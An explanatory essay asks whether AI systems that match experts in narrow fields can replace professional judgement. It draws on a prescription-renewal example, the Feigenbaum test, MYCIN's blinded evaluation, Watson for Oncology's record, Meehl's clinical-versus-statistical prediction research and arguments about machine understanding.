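# Can an AI System That Performs Like a Human Expert in a Narrow Field Replace Professional Judgement?

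## What would it mean to behave like an expert, and what is professional judgement?

Most societies reserve certain decisions in medicine, law and accountancy for people who have trained for years and hold a licence. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have built AI systems that make some of these decisions, each limited to one kind of task, such as choosing an antibiotic, reading a scan or checking a contract. A narrow system may consist of hand-written rules, a classifier trained on past cases, or a general language model set to one task. Some have reached expert-level performance, meaning that they match or exceed the results of qualified people on a stated test. Whether that justifies handing over the decision depends partly on how much of a professional's work the test covers.

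### Renewing a prescription

Suppose a patient writes to a doctor's surgery asking for another six months of ramipril, a common drug for high blood pressure. Pilot schemes in Utah have tried AI systems on such requests. If we treat the patient's request as a question, we need only answer yes or no and give the dose.

The doctor who signs the prescription has more to do. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, allows them to prescribe only with adequate knowledge of the patient's health (*Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices*). They should also ask about other treatment, including medicines bought over the counter. This matters here because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with ramipril, can harm the kidneys. For repeat prescriptions, the GMC expects doctors to make sure that the right patient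 gets the right dose and that someone monitors the patient's condition. At each review they should confirm that the patient takes the drug as directed, tolerates it and still needs it.

Now suppose the request came five weeks late and the record has no blood pressure reading from the past fourteen months, but the patient mentions neither fact. A late request can mean that the patient has been skipping tablets, as the GMC warns, in which case a high reading would not be a reason to raise the dose. The missing reading is also a lapse, because *Hypertension in adults*, a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), recommends a review every year. The doctor might issue one month's supply and ask the patient to come in. Whatever the doctor decides, they then have to explain the decision, say what to do about side effects, set a review date, record their reasons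 and answer for the result.

In this story, professional judgement is everything beyond the yes-or-no answer: framing the problem, finding missing facts, spotting exceptions, weighing the client's interests and taking responsibility for the consequences.

Framing is easy to overlook because it happens before anyone poses a question. The philosopher Donald Schon (1984), in *The Reflective Practitioner*, illustrated it with an exercise from the economist Herbert Simon. The solver gets a list of foods with their prices and nutrients, and must find the cheapest diet that stays under 2,000 calories a day and includes rutabaga no more than once a week. A standard optimisation method will solve that. In practice nobody supplies the list and the limits, so the practitioner must first turn a messy situation into a well-formed problem. In the ramipril case, "what dose?" and "is the patient taking it?"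 are different problems, and the request points only to the easier one.

A transaction can pass every check on a list and still be suspicious. The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors in the UK, gives an example in its *Professional Judgement Guidance* (2022), in which a trainee audits a grant payment by a government department. The grant agreement sets no performance conditions, the bank statements match, the accounting policy allows the entry, and the total stays within the award. But the payment is three times the monthly average and falls in the last month of the year. The trainee takes it to a manager, who knows that the department is about to underspend its budget and has an incentive to hide that, and they agree to investigate further.

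Answering for the result is harder to classify as a skill. The statistician Gorst-Rasmussen (2026), in *Statistical Leadership of What?*, defines it as owing an account of one's choices to someone entitled to ask for it and to reject it. "A model can supply an account, but it cannot owe one", because it loses nothing when people remember its mistakes, and a user who dislikes its objection can ask again. Gorst-Rasmussen also considers the counterargument that nobody expects a well-tested instrument to answer for its readings. The counterargument has force, but someone still has to decide that a given case is ordinary enough for the instrument, and that person then owes the account.

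A professional role also differs from the tasks within it. Economists who study automation usually split occupations into tasks. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) does this and includes a category for tacit judgement, where "the expert knows more than they can tell", as when an experienced nurse recognises distress in a patient who has not spoken. Task lists make it possible to compare people with machines, but they are worse at capturing the work of noticing which task a case calls for, or of remaining the patient's doctor after the task is done. Auditors already make this distinction among humans. Under the FRC guidance, an auditor may get information from an outside expert but cannot delegate the judgement to that expert.

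*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which grades legal knowledge separately from the ability to judge a case. The models could recall and quote legal norms, but none passed the part that required a written judgment on a dispute. GPT-4.1 scored 37 out of 100, Claude 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

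Professional judgement does not guarantee good decisions, either. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that intuition deserves trust where the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) starts from this finding. A doctor who renews a prescription and never hears that the patient later had a stroke gets very little feedback. The FRC attributes the most significant quality problems it has found in audits to auditors' poor use of judgement.

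### Why states license professionals

The patient can check almost none of this. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that point in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Dent had practised medicine for six years when West Virginia began to require a certificate. The board of health refused him one because it did not consider his college reputable, and a court fined him fifty dollars for practising anyway. The justices upheld the law. They reasoned that health and life depend on medicine and that anyone may need a doctor, but that "comparatively few can judge of the qualifications of learning and skill" that a doctor has. Patients therefore rely on a licence from a body that can judge those qualifications.

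West Virginia licensed doctors who had a diploma, ten years of practice or a pass in an examination. The examination route counts against the view that test results can never be enough. But the examiners were testing people, so they could reasonably assume that someone who described the right treatment would also notice when a patient failed to turn up, and could be held to account afterwards. Each of those assumptions needs separate evidence when applied to a machine.

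### The Feigenbaum test

Even if clients cannot judge expert work, other experts can. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, designed a test that uses them as judges. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to call a computer intelligent if a human judge could not tell its conversation from a person's. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, objected that this forces the judge to assess many abilities in a single verdict. A machine with Einstein's gift for physics but a poor grasp of everyday language would fail Turing's test.

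The Feigenbaum test confines the contest to expert fields. The organisers pick three from natural science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies plays against the computer. Another member from the same field, who cannot see which player is which, poses problems and asks for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The conversation may stay within the field's jargon, so that command of ordinary language does not decide the result. The organisers can repeat the game with different pairs of experts to make the result statistically stronger. The computer passes if the judge in at least one of the three fields cannot reliably tell it from the human player.

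A machine that passed would have given answers and explanations that held up under open-ended questioning by someone near the top of the field, which is a harder test than most licensing exams. Passing would not show whether the machine understands anything, because the judge assesses its behaviour and ignores how it works.

It would also leave most of what happened in the ramipril case untested. The judge brings a problem that is already framed, with no patient and no reading missing from a record. In a later talk, *Some Scientific and Engineering Challenges for the Mid-term Future Of AI*, Feigenbaum (2004) noted that such challenges do not require the full range of common sense that Turing's test does. Common sense is a fair part of what makes a doctor wonder about a late request.

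The test also measures resemblance to a human expert, so a computer that shares its profession's mistakes can pass, while a far better one can fail because its answers are recognisably different. Feigenbaum called it a paradox that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to tell from the human. A few rounds of conversation also cannot reveal an error that occurs once in a thousand cases, which is the kind that matters if a system is to renew hundreds of thousands of prescriptions.

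### How three kinds of system produce an answer

A rule-based expert system stores knowledge as if–then statements, which engineers usually draw from interviews with specialists. A separate program, the inference engine, applies these rules to the case. It might start from the conclusion "renew", find a rule that requires a blood pressure reading from the past year, and prompt the user for one if the record has none. The chain of rules also serves as an explanation. MYCIN, a 1970s program for choosing antibiotics, worked this way. Feigenbaum thought the knowledge mattered far more than the reasoning. In a medical emergency, he would want to go to Stanford's medical school rather than its mathematics department, even though the mathematicians were powerful reasoners. The drawback is that if nobody wrote a rule about late requests, lateness has no effect on the output.

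A trained classifier is built from past cases rather than from rules that someone wrote. Developers collect perhaps 50,000 renewal requests, each labelled "renewed" or "referred", and turn each into numbers such as age, dose and days since the last request. A training procedure then adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as it can. For a new request, the classifier computes a score, and the software renews if the score clears a threshold. The classifier may pick up the link between lateness and trouble even if nobody programmed it to look for one. However, it cannot use a fact that is missing from its inputs, and if the labels record what doctors did, it will reproduce their habits, including the bad ones.

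A language model with document retrieval works on text. Developers train the model to predict the next fragment of a word across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. When the request arrives, software searches the patient's record and the current guidelines for relevant passages and adds those it finds to the model's input. The model then generates a reply one fragment at a time, based on all the text so far. Such a system can comment on the late request, ask about ibuprofen and draft the letter to the patient, so it covers more of professional judgement than a classifier does. Retrieval gives the model sources to draw on but does not guarantee a correct reply, because the search can miss the passage that matters and the model can write something that the passage does not support.

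### Accuracy, agreement rate and calibration

Suppose a doctor and a system each decide the same 100 renewal requests, and a panel later works out the right decision for each from full records and follow-up. The results might look like this:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 80 | 3 |
| **System wrong** | 5 | 12 |

Accuracy is the share of cases that a decision-maker gets right, which is 83% for the system and 85% for the doctor. The agreement rate is the share in which the two reach the same decision, right or wrong. Here it is 92%, because both are right in 80% of cases and both are wrong in 12%. A developer who reported only the agreement rate would count the twelve shared mistakes as successes. A perfect system would agree with this doctor in only 85% of cases.

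The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned makers of diagnostic tests in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that "two tests could agree and both be wrong." Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, the best available method of establishing the truth. In much professional work, the only candidate is a panel of other professionals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) concedes that scoring answers by their distance from a panel's range can reward agreement with a mistaken panel.

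Accuracy can also mislead when one kind of error is worse than the other. In an example from the FDA, a test gives the right result for 212 of 220 people, or 96%, but misses seven of the 51 who have the condition.

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Suppose the system reports 95% confidence in 60 of the renewal requests and 65% in the other 40. If it is right in 57 of the 60 and 26 of the 40, it is well calibrated, and the total is still 83. If it reported 95% for all 100, its accuracy would be the same but its confidence would be much too high. Reporting 83% every time would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the safe cases from the doubtful ones.

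### Assistance and replacement

With assistance, a qualified person still decides each case. The system may draft the renewal, but it takes effect only if the doctor approves it. With replacement, the system's output takes effect without a qualified person deciding the case. In full replacement, the system decides every request it receives. In replacement with escalation, it decides some requests and passes the others to a professional.

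With escalation, the calibrated system above would decide the 60 high-confidence cases and send the other 40 to a doctor, so it would make three errors itself instead of seventeen. The doctor can still get some of the 40 wrong, and the benefit depends on the system sending the right cases. If it classifies the late ramipril request as routine, no doctor will see the request.

Official labels do not match these distinctions exactly. The American Medical Association maintains the codes that US doctors use to report and bill for their services, and its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies medical software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. Software counts as autonomous at Level I even though a physician must accept or reject each recommendation, which is still assistance. At Level II, the action goes ahead unless someone uses the opportunity to stop it. At Level III, the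 software starts treatment by itself, and physicians review its performance, typically over many interventions. Levels II and III are both replacement, because a case can be completed without a physician deciding anything. No level describes a system that decides some cases and escalates the rest.

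## What happened to earlier systems that matched experts?

MYCIN, a 1970s program for choosing antibiotics, outscored Stanford's own specialists in a blinded test, but its advice was awkward to get and doctors never used it in routine care. Four decades later, IBM sold cancer treatment advice under the name Watson to hospitals on five continents. That advice was often not good enough, and IBM eventually dropped the product.

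### The blinded test of MYCIN

MYCIN's developers tested its advice three times. In the first two tests, specialists reviewed its recommendations for patients with bacteria in the blood and approved about 75% of them each time. The developers later wrote in *The Problem of Evaluation* that they had wanted 90%. But the reviewers knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold this against it. One objected that you would have to see a patient to judge how sick they were. No one knew what score a human specialist would have got, either.

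The third test dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat it before the laboratory has identified the organism, so they choose drugs that cover the likely causes. A physician who did not know MYCIN's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis.

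MYCIN worked from a written summary of each case up to the start of treatment. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) and a medical student used the same summaries, with no time limit and any textbooks they liked. The tenth set of prescriptions was the treatment the county hospital had actually given. Eight specialists from other institutions marked every prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. They saw the prescriptions in random order and did not know that one prescriber was a program.

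| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
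| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The evaluators accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, against a mean of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. MYCIN, three of the specialists and the county hospital's doctors all covered the treatable pathogen in every case, but in six cases the hospital's doctors prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. Five of the other prescribers' seven failures to cover a treatable pathogen came from a single case of tuberculous meningitis. One subtle clue to that disease was a week of headache and other neurological symptoms before admission, and MYCIN's rules checked for such clues every time.

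MYCIN led the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, across just ten cases. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but not that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN performed at their level.

The evaluators also often disagreed with one another. In a later analysis of the same data, the developers found that two evaluators picked at random would disagree about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the evaluators chose penicillin. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. Given this disagreement, MYCIN's score of 65% is much better than it sounds. When the developers scored the evaluators' own choices against one another, the average was about 70%, and half of the evaluators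 scored higher than MYCIN. The evaluators' scores may have been inflated, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own.

The summaries also gave MYCIN the history, examination findings and laboratory results, so it never had to examine a patient or decide which facts belonged in the record. The comparison was fair to the human prescribers, who had the same summaries, but it left out much of what the doctor did in the ramipril case.

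### Why doctors did not use it

MYCIN was fully working by the late 1970s, and its developers could have tried it in a hospital with little extra effort. They decided not to because they expected doctors to reject the system for "mundane reasons", as they explained in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, although data on antibiotic use suggested that they needed help.

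Using MYCIN was also slow. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already stored. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The developers considered linking it to the laboratory's computers, but they lacked the resources, and a research machine could not have provided reliable service anyway.

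From late 1978, MYCIN's developers kept it only for demonstrations and student projects. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the developers wanted to work on newer designs. Within five years MYCIN's knowledge was badly out of date, because new antibiotics, the third-generation cephalosporins, had changed the treatment of several common infections.

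Accounts of what happened to MYCIN often mention legal worries. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a workshop report, gives both these worries and the half hour of data entry as reasons. The developers didn't include legal worries in their own list of reasons, although Yu and colleagues had named legal implications among the questions still open in 1979.

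ONCOCIN, the same group's next system, supports the developers' explanation. It advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and Stanford's oncology clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. Doctors spent five to seven minutes entering the patient's data on a screen that looked like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. They could change whatever treatment the program proposed. ONCOCIN also had an easier job than MYCIN in one respect, because the trials came with written treatment plans that the developers could turn into rules.

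### McCarthy's cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called expert systems "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). He meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and that they usually do not detect their own limits.

McCarthy's paper gives the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline for this patient and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up, because cholera kills through loss of fluid. MYCIN's rules went straight from facts about the patient to a choice of drug. They could not represent illness or death, and they did not predict what would happen to the patient. Under the heading *Common Sense Knowledge*, McCarthy added that no AI formalism of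 the time could conveniently express two things happening at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid.

The example is arguably unfair, because MYCIN's developers built it for blood infections and meningitis, and any doctor would know to replace the fluids. McCarthy largely accepted this. In the discussion printed with the paper's last part, *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed any of its own.

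The example is a strong objection to replacing a doctor with MYCIN, though a weak one to using it as an assistant. Without a doctor, nobody would notice the missing fluids or that the case was outside the program's field. The blinded test could not have exposed this weakness, because all ten patients had meningitis.

### From *Jeopardy!* to cancer

In 2011 an IBM computer called Watson beat Ken Jennings, a record-setting champion, at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The next day IBM advertised that it was exploring uses in health care, finance, law and academia. David Ferrucci, the scientist who led the project, had warned colleagues against promising too much, according to Lohr (2021), in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*. Ferrucci explained that his team had engineered Watson to identify word patterns and predict correct answers for a trivia game, and that it might well fail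 a reading test for seven-year-olds. (The philosopher John Searle denied that it understood anything at all.)

Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, suggested starting with a narrow task, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. IBM's managers chose cancer treatment instead. Their first large project, with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, was meant to read patients' records and the research literature and then recommend treatments. Watson could not reliably interpret doctors' notes, with their abbreviations and errors, and it lost access to patient data when the hospital changed its records system. MD Anderson ended the project after four years and $62 million.

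A second product, Watson for Oncology, did reach the market. IBM developed it with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Hospital staff entered a patient's details, and the software listed treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), with links to published studies. The recommendations came from a small group of Sloan Kettering doctors, who told the system what to recommend for each kind of patient, though many users assumed they came from the studies. Reporters described the doctors' role in a 2017 article for the medical news site STAT, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The training did not take into account whether earlier patients had survived.

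The reporters watched one training session, on bladder cancer. The doctors had to choose a colour for treatments after six rounds of chemotherapy had failed. One of them complained that there was no evidence to go on, but they chose anyway. A hospital abroad would then have seen a green recommendation with nothing to show how unsure the doctors had been.

Watson's links to studies could also mislead. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked it about patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson recommended a drug that doctors normally keep for cancer that has spread, and cited a study of patients whose cancer had spread. Kang could not find out why. MYCIN could at least show the rules behind its advice.

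### How good was Watson's advice?

IBM and its customers mostly judged Watson for Oncology by how often its treatment recommendations agreed with doctors' choices. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled studies that compared Watson with hospitals' own teams of cancer specialists. The teams' choices were among Watson's green (recommended) or orange (for consideration) options for 81.5% of 1,807 patients. In a larger set of 2,463 patients, they were among the green options for 52.7%. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and decided not to buy the system.

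These figures are weak evidence of whether Watson was right. Some disagreements had nothing to do with medicine. In South Korea, for example, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson most often recommended for breast cancer. High agreement is also weak evidence, because both sides can make the same mistake. Andrew Norden, Watson Health's deputy health chief, wrote internally that IBM had designed its agreement studies "in a way that makes negative findings unlikely".

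That remark comes from slides that Norden presented to colleagues in 2017, which STAT later obtained for *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018). According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Norden blamed the training, which used invented patients rather than real ones. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and one or two doctors set the answers for each cancer type.

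Sloan Kettering replied that the bleeding patient was probably part of system testing and not a real person. The documents mention no harm to patients. Sloan Kettering also defended the invented cases, saying that standards of care change quickly, so old records show outdated treatments. That is a reasonable argument for not relying on records alone, but it doesn't explain why so few doctors set the answers.

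The best evidence on Watson came late, in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). The study used a blinded design much like MYCIN's, and Edward Shortliffe, who had created MYCIN, was a co-author. It compared Watson's recommendation with the doctor's chosen treatment in 313 pairs from a hospital in Bangkok. Where the two differed, a panel of the hospital's cancer specialists judged them without knowing which was which. The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 pairs (24%) and the doctor's in 47 (15%). When both were acceptable but the panel preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the doctor's 14 times.

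Watson therefore did worse than the doctors, but not hopelessly worse. The comparison somewhat favoured the doctors, because "acceptable" meant consistent with practice at the hospital where both they and the panel worked. On the other hand, IBM paid for the study, and the researchers excluded cases where Watson's recommended treatment was not available in Thailand.

Watson may have been most useful where there was no specialist to compare it with. At a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, general doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. The manager who reported this said patients were getting top-level expertise they would otherwise have lacked, but he worked for the hospital's majority owner, and nobody had published results for the patients. The doctors still signed off each treatment, so Watson was officially assisting them, but if they couldn't tell a good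 suggestion from a bad one, it came close to replacing their judgement.

IBM shelved Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022 it agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to an investment firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). IBM had spent over $4 billion buying companies for that business.

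### How language models differ

MYCIN and Watson for Oncology both depended on people to prepare their inputs and keep their knowledge current. At a Florida hospital, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into Watson. Mark Kris, who led Watson's training at Sloan Kettering, said that guidelines for advanced lung cancer had once changed worldwide within a week, and that nobody could update Watson that fast. Watson could not simply read the new papers, either. Kris later pointed out that the detail that changes a doctor's practice may not be a paper's main finding (BigDATAwire, 2021).

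Current language models need much less of this work. They can read doctors' notes as written, and with document retrieval they can use a guideline on the day it is published. They also draw on far more than one specialty. A model asked about cholera would almost certainly mention fluids, because nearly every text on the disease does. Language models have also been compared with professionals on much broader tests than ten cases of meningitis.

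Neither earlier system offers much reassurance about how a model handles questions beyond its knowledge, though. When a user entered a bacterium that MYCIN had no rules for, it replied "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. A language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, including one it has no good basis for answering. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) judged that year's language models unsafe for specialist advice on infections, MYCIN's field, partly because they so often made things up.

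## Does it matter whether the system understands?

MYCIN's rules could not represent illness or death, yet specialists rated its prescriptions about as highly as their colleagues'. Some people conclude that understanding doesn't matter and that we should judge a narrow system by its results, as we judge a thermometer. Others respond that McCarthy's cholera patient would die because the program did not understand what it was treating. The argument has lasted half a century, partly because people expect different things from understanding.

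### The AI fallacy

In 1988 Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, helped launch a commercial expert system for legal questions. It told users whether the Latent Damage Act, a British law of 1986, applied to them and whether it was too late to sue. Its rules came from Phillip Capper, the leading expert on the Act. Developers then assumed that a system could match an expert only if the expert explained how they worked. They thought no computer would beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, because he could have offered only a few tips and an appeal to intuition. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player considers about 100 in a turn.

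In *The Future of the Professions*, Susskind and Susskind (2018) call the developers' assumption the "AI fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a machine can equal an expert only if its makers "replicate the thinking processes of human specialists". They believe professionals make this mistake when they say that no machine could exercise judgement. The Susskinds ask instead, "To what problem is judgment the solution?" Their answer is uncertainty. People consult a professional when the facts are unclear or when they can't tell what kind of situation they are in. On this view, if a machine deals with that uncertainty better than a person, its lack of judgement doesn't matter. Their example is a Stanford system that determined from photographs whether skin lesions were cancerous, as accurately as leading dermatologists. It drew on 129,450 past cases, more than a dermatologist sees in a lifetime.

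Susskind (2018) argues in *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* that clients want outcomes rather than professionals. He once opened a talk to two thousand neurosurgeons by telling them that patients want health, not neurosurgeons. Litigants, likewise, want a fair and final end to their dispute. A machine's inability to deliver a closing speech doesn't protect barristers' work if an online court decides the case from written submissions.

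The AI fallacy is a real fallacy because a system need not think like a doctor to match one, but that doesn't show that any particular system does. Chess is also an unusually favourable example, because the rules define winning, both sides see the whole board, and nobody disputes the result. In the ramipril case, by contrast, much of the work was noticing that the record had no recent blood pressure reading. The term "uncertainty" is also too broad. A classifier can reduce uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant, but no number of photographs will show whether a frail 88-year-old would want it removed.

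Susskind accepts that clients may not want what they need, and that a new system may depend on the old one to keep it going. The second concession is larger than he makes it sound. Watson for Oncology took its recommendations from doctors at Sloan Kettering, and a classifier that learns from doctors' decisions needs doctors to go on making them.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Better evidence for the Susskinds' side comes from psychology. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining facts about a person. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the facts over, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a view. In statistical prediction, an equation or table turns the facts into an answer without any understanding of the person, and the same facts always give the same answer.

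Meehl found about 20 studies that compared statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well. In all but one, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's admission that the evidence had "defects and ambiguities".

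The result held up as the studies accumulated. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better than the clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. (Meehl's own later summary put the share favouring clinicians at no more than 5%.) In the remaining studies the two were close. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found the statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

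An average gain of 10% is modest, and in many studies the choice of method made little difference. But when the two methods perform equally well, the formula is preferable if a clerk can apply it in a minute and the alternative takes an hour of a psychologist's time.

A simple formula can beat someone with years of training largely because it is consistent. Suppose a doctor scores patients by how likely they are to stop taking their tablets. Part of each score reflects a sensible weighing of late requests, side effects and past lapses. The rest varies with tiredness, the previous patient and other irrelevant things. Suppose also that the sensible part alone would correlate at 0.50 with what patients later do, and that the random part has a standard deviation three-quarters as large. The random part widens the spread of scores by a factor of √(1 + 0.75²), or 1.25, without adding any information,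 so the correlation falls by the same factor, from 0.50 to 0.40. A formula that applied the doctor's usual weights to every patient would bring it back to 0.50.

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported on clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality tests. He showed that equations fitted to the clinicians' own judgements were more accurate than most of the clinicians.

A formula can also have better weights to begin with. Statisticians estimate them from hundreds of cases with known outcomes, and the weights stay the same until someone changes them. A doctor may give too much weight to one memorable patient, and often never learns how the others fared.

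These studies mostly tested how well people and formulas combine facts that someone had already collected. People seem to be good at collecting information and rather worse at combining it. Meehl's evidence is therefore a strong argument for letting formulas combine the facts, but it is much weaker evidence about framing the problem or finding the missing fact. MYCIN's blinded test had the same limit.

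### The broken leg

Meehl also described the kind of case in which a person should overrule the formula. In his example, an equation uses facts such as a professor's age, academic field and introversion to give a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would then overrule the equation, which has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one.

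The broken-leg example is persuasive because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. Real exceptions are usually less clear-cut, and someone free to overrule a formula may see exceptions where there are none. For a yes-or-no prediction, overruling improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person steps in. Suppose a formula gets 80 of 100 cases right and a doctor reverses ten of its answers. If six of the ten were wrong, accuracy rises to 82. If only three were wrong, it falls to 76, even though the doctor caught three real mistakes and will probably remember them.

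A language model can take "broke his leg on Tuesday" into account when it appears in the notes, even if nobody planned for it, which neither Meehl's equations nor MYCIN could do. The fact still has to be in the notes or come up in answer to a question from the model. A person can see at once that a broken leg rules out the cinema, without data on injured professors, because they know what legs are for. That kind of knowledge is at least part of what most people mean by understanding.

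### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Some writers on medical ethics use such examples to defend opaque AI systems. They argue that because medicine accepts a drug when trials show that it works, even if no one can explain why, it should judge AI by the same standard. On this view, rejecting a more accurate system because it is harder to explain is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes that phrase and disagrees with it.

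Doctors have also harmed many patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. More of them developed cancer and more died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

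This is a good argument against requiring an explanation of how a system works, but it supports only systems that have passed something like a drug trial, with real patients, outcomes that matter and a stated use. The agreement studies of Watson for Oncology were not trials of this kind. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because aspirin is the same molecule every year, whereas a supplier can change a model overnight. Knowing how a treatment fails can make up for not knowing how it works. Doctors who can't explain lithium know that it can poison people and damage the kidneys, so they order regular blood tests.

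*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that this gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. This is a reasonable argument about systems that assist doctors, since a system that doctors ignore helps nobody. It is weaker for systems that replace doctors, because no clinician is deciding the case. Blackman, who reviewed the arguments on both sides in 2025, found the argument against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole. That seems right, because a doctor who gets a strange recommendation can look for other evidence before acting on it. When the system acts alone, only its testing and its own safeguards can protect the patient from a strange output.

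### Searle's room and Dreyfus's experts

The best-known argument that computers don't understand comes from John Searle, who applied it to Watson in the Wall Street Journal in 2011, soon after the quiz. In the article, quoted in Warthen's *Just FYI*, Searle imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English instruction book. He knows no Chinese, but when people outside pass in questions written in Chinese, he follows the book's rules for which symbols to hand back. His answers are good enough that the people outside think someone in the room speaks the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle takes this to show that computers manipulate symbols by their form and have no access to their meaning. On this view, Watson did not understand the questions or know it had won.

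Other philosophers dispute this. *AI prediction case study 3* points out how much of the argument rests on intuition, since we have to trust our sense that the room only shuffles symbols and that human brains do something more. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the argument an "intuition pump". Another common reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system, including the book, might understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

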